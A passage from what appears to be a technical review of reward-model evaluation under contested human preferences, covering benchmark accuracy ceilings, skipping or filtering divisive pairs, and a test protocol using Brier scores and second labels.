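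They sensibly recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement, but the table exaggerates the model's shortfall on unanimous items because annotators agree perfectly on those items by definition. When people split 90/10 on a pair, five annotators will be unanimous 59% of the time, yet a sixth would still disagree with them on one pair in ten. A fairer test would use some of the votes to sort the items and the rest to measure agreement. A developer with only one label per pair cannot sort them this way, and so cannot tell whether a model's errors fall on contested pairs or clear ones.

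### Contested pairs in benchmarks

Reward-model benchmarks mostly measure whether a model picks the right response. Wang and colleagues used five current benchmarks: RewardBench v2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The scores they report measure how often the model ranks a designated response above one or more alternatives, so a more accurate predicted share doesn't raise the score unless it changes the ranking.

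One way to avoid contested pairs is to choose tasks with checkable answers. JudgeBench does this with questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and part of PPE similarly tests correctness. Another way is to take a majority vote, as researchers do with PandaLM's three expert judgments per pair. But when preferences split 60/40, a majority of three judges prefers the less popular response 35% of the time.

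The strongest model in Wang and colleagues' comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 70.6% on the part of PPE that measures human preference and between 73.4% and 82.6% on everything else. This could mean the model is worse at predicting taste than correctness, or that 70.6% is near the highest score possible on those pairs. Researchers often rank reward models by their average score across benchmarks, which combines tasks where the highest possible score is near 100% with tasks where nobody has measured it.

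Some evaluations let a model skip pairs when its prediction is uncertain. Wang and colleagues sampled many rewards for each response and skipped the 30% of pairs whose sampled rewards overlapped most, which raised accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs from 80.8% to 88.1%. This gain does not show that the skipped pairs were contested, because the same approach raised accuracy by 6.2 points on competition-style mathematics problems, where the correct answer does not depend on taste. A gain from skipping pairs also would not show that a model had improved. If half of all pairs split 60/40 and half split 90/10, a model that predicts every share correctly is 75% accurate on all pairs and 90% accurate when it skips the 60/40 pairs.

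### Filtering out divisive prompts

Zhang and colleagues propose removing contested prompts from general benchmarks. The 50 WildBench prompts that their classifier rated most divisive illustrate why, because WildBench uses a language model to judge responses.

On the 21 prompts where some models complied and others refused, WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. On six underspecified prompts, one of the models asked for clarification, and it lost on five. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, a language-model judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked a question. People disagree about whether a model should comply or refuse, and whether it should cover several interpretations or ask a question, so a benchmark that always favours one option penalises developers who chose the other.

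Removing such prompts makes a general leaderboard fairer but makes the benchmark useless for testing predicted shares. Suppose 70% of pairs split 90/10 and the rest split 55/45, and a model always predicts 90% for the more popular response. On the full set, only 79.5% of votes go to that response, so the test shows that the model is overconfident. If filtering removes every 55/45 pair, the figure rises to 90% and the model appears perfectly calibrated. Developers who tune their models on the filtered set would have no reason to fix an error that affects 30% of the original pairs.

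The filter also makes mistakes because the classifier detects diverging pairs only moderately well. If the classifier shares a weakness with the reward models under test, such as not detecting that people disagree about length, the pairs that would reveal this weakness stay in the benchmark, each labeled with a single winner. It would be better to move contested prompts to a separate part of the benchmark, collect several votes on each, and score the predicted share instead of the winner.

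### A test protocol for single-label data

A developer whose data contain one judgment per pair can still run a meaningful test.

1. **Hold out a random sample before training.** Split by prompt, so that no test prompt also appears in the training data. Keep every label, including those that look like mistakes.
2. **Compare models on the same pairs.** Use the Brier score, and include a constant 50%, a model that knows only the lengths of the responses, and a temperature-scaled version of the main model. Compute the standard error from the differences on individual pairs. If one annotator or prompt supplied many of the pairs, resample whole annotators or prompts instead.
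3. **Check calibration against the individual votes.** If the model reads both responses together, average its predictions over the two orders first.
4. **Search for errors that calibration averages away.** Within each group of similar predictions, split the pairs by topic, difference in length or whether a response is a refusal. Alternatively, train a second model to predict the labels from the text and the first model's prediction. If it has a lower Brier score on new pairs, the improvement is a lower bound on the first model's squared error.
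5. **Report the error as a range.** The upper end is the model's own Brier score, and the lower end is the largest improvement that any other model achieved. Without further labels, claims about accuracy on individual pairs should go no further than this.
6. **Buy second labels on about 1,000 random test pairs.** Use different annotators from the same pool, and don't show them the first label. The average of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) then replaces the range with an estimate. If the original annotators are no longer available, it is worth searching the data for pairs that two people happened to judge, though these may be unusually common requests.

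At the $0.10 to $0.70 per judgment that *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates, the second labels would cost between $100 and $700.
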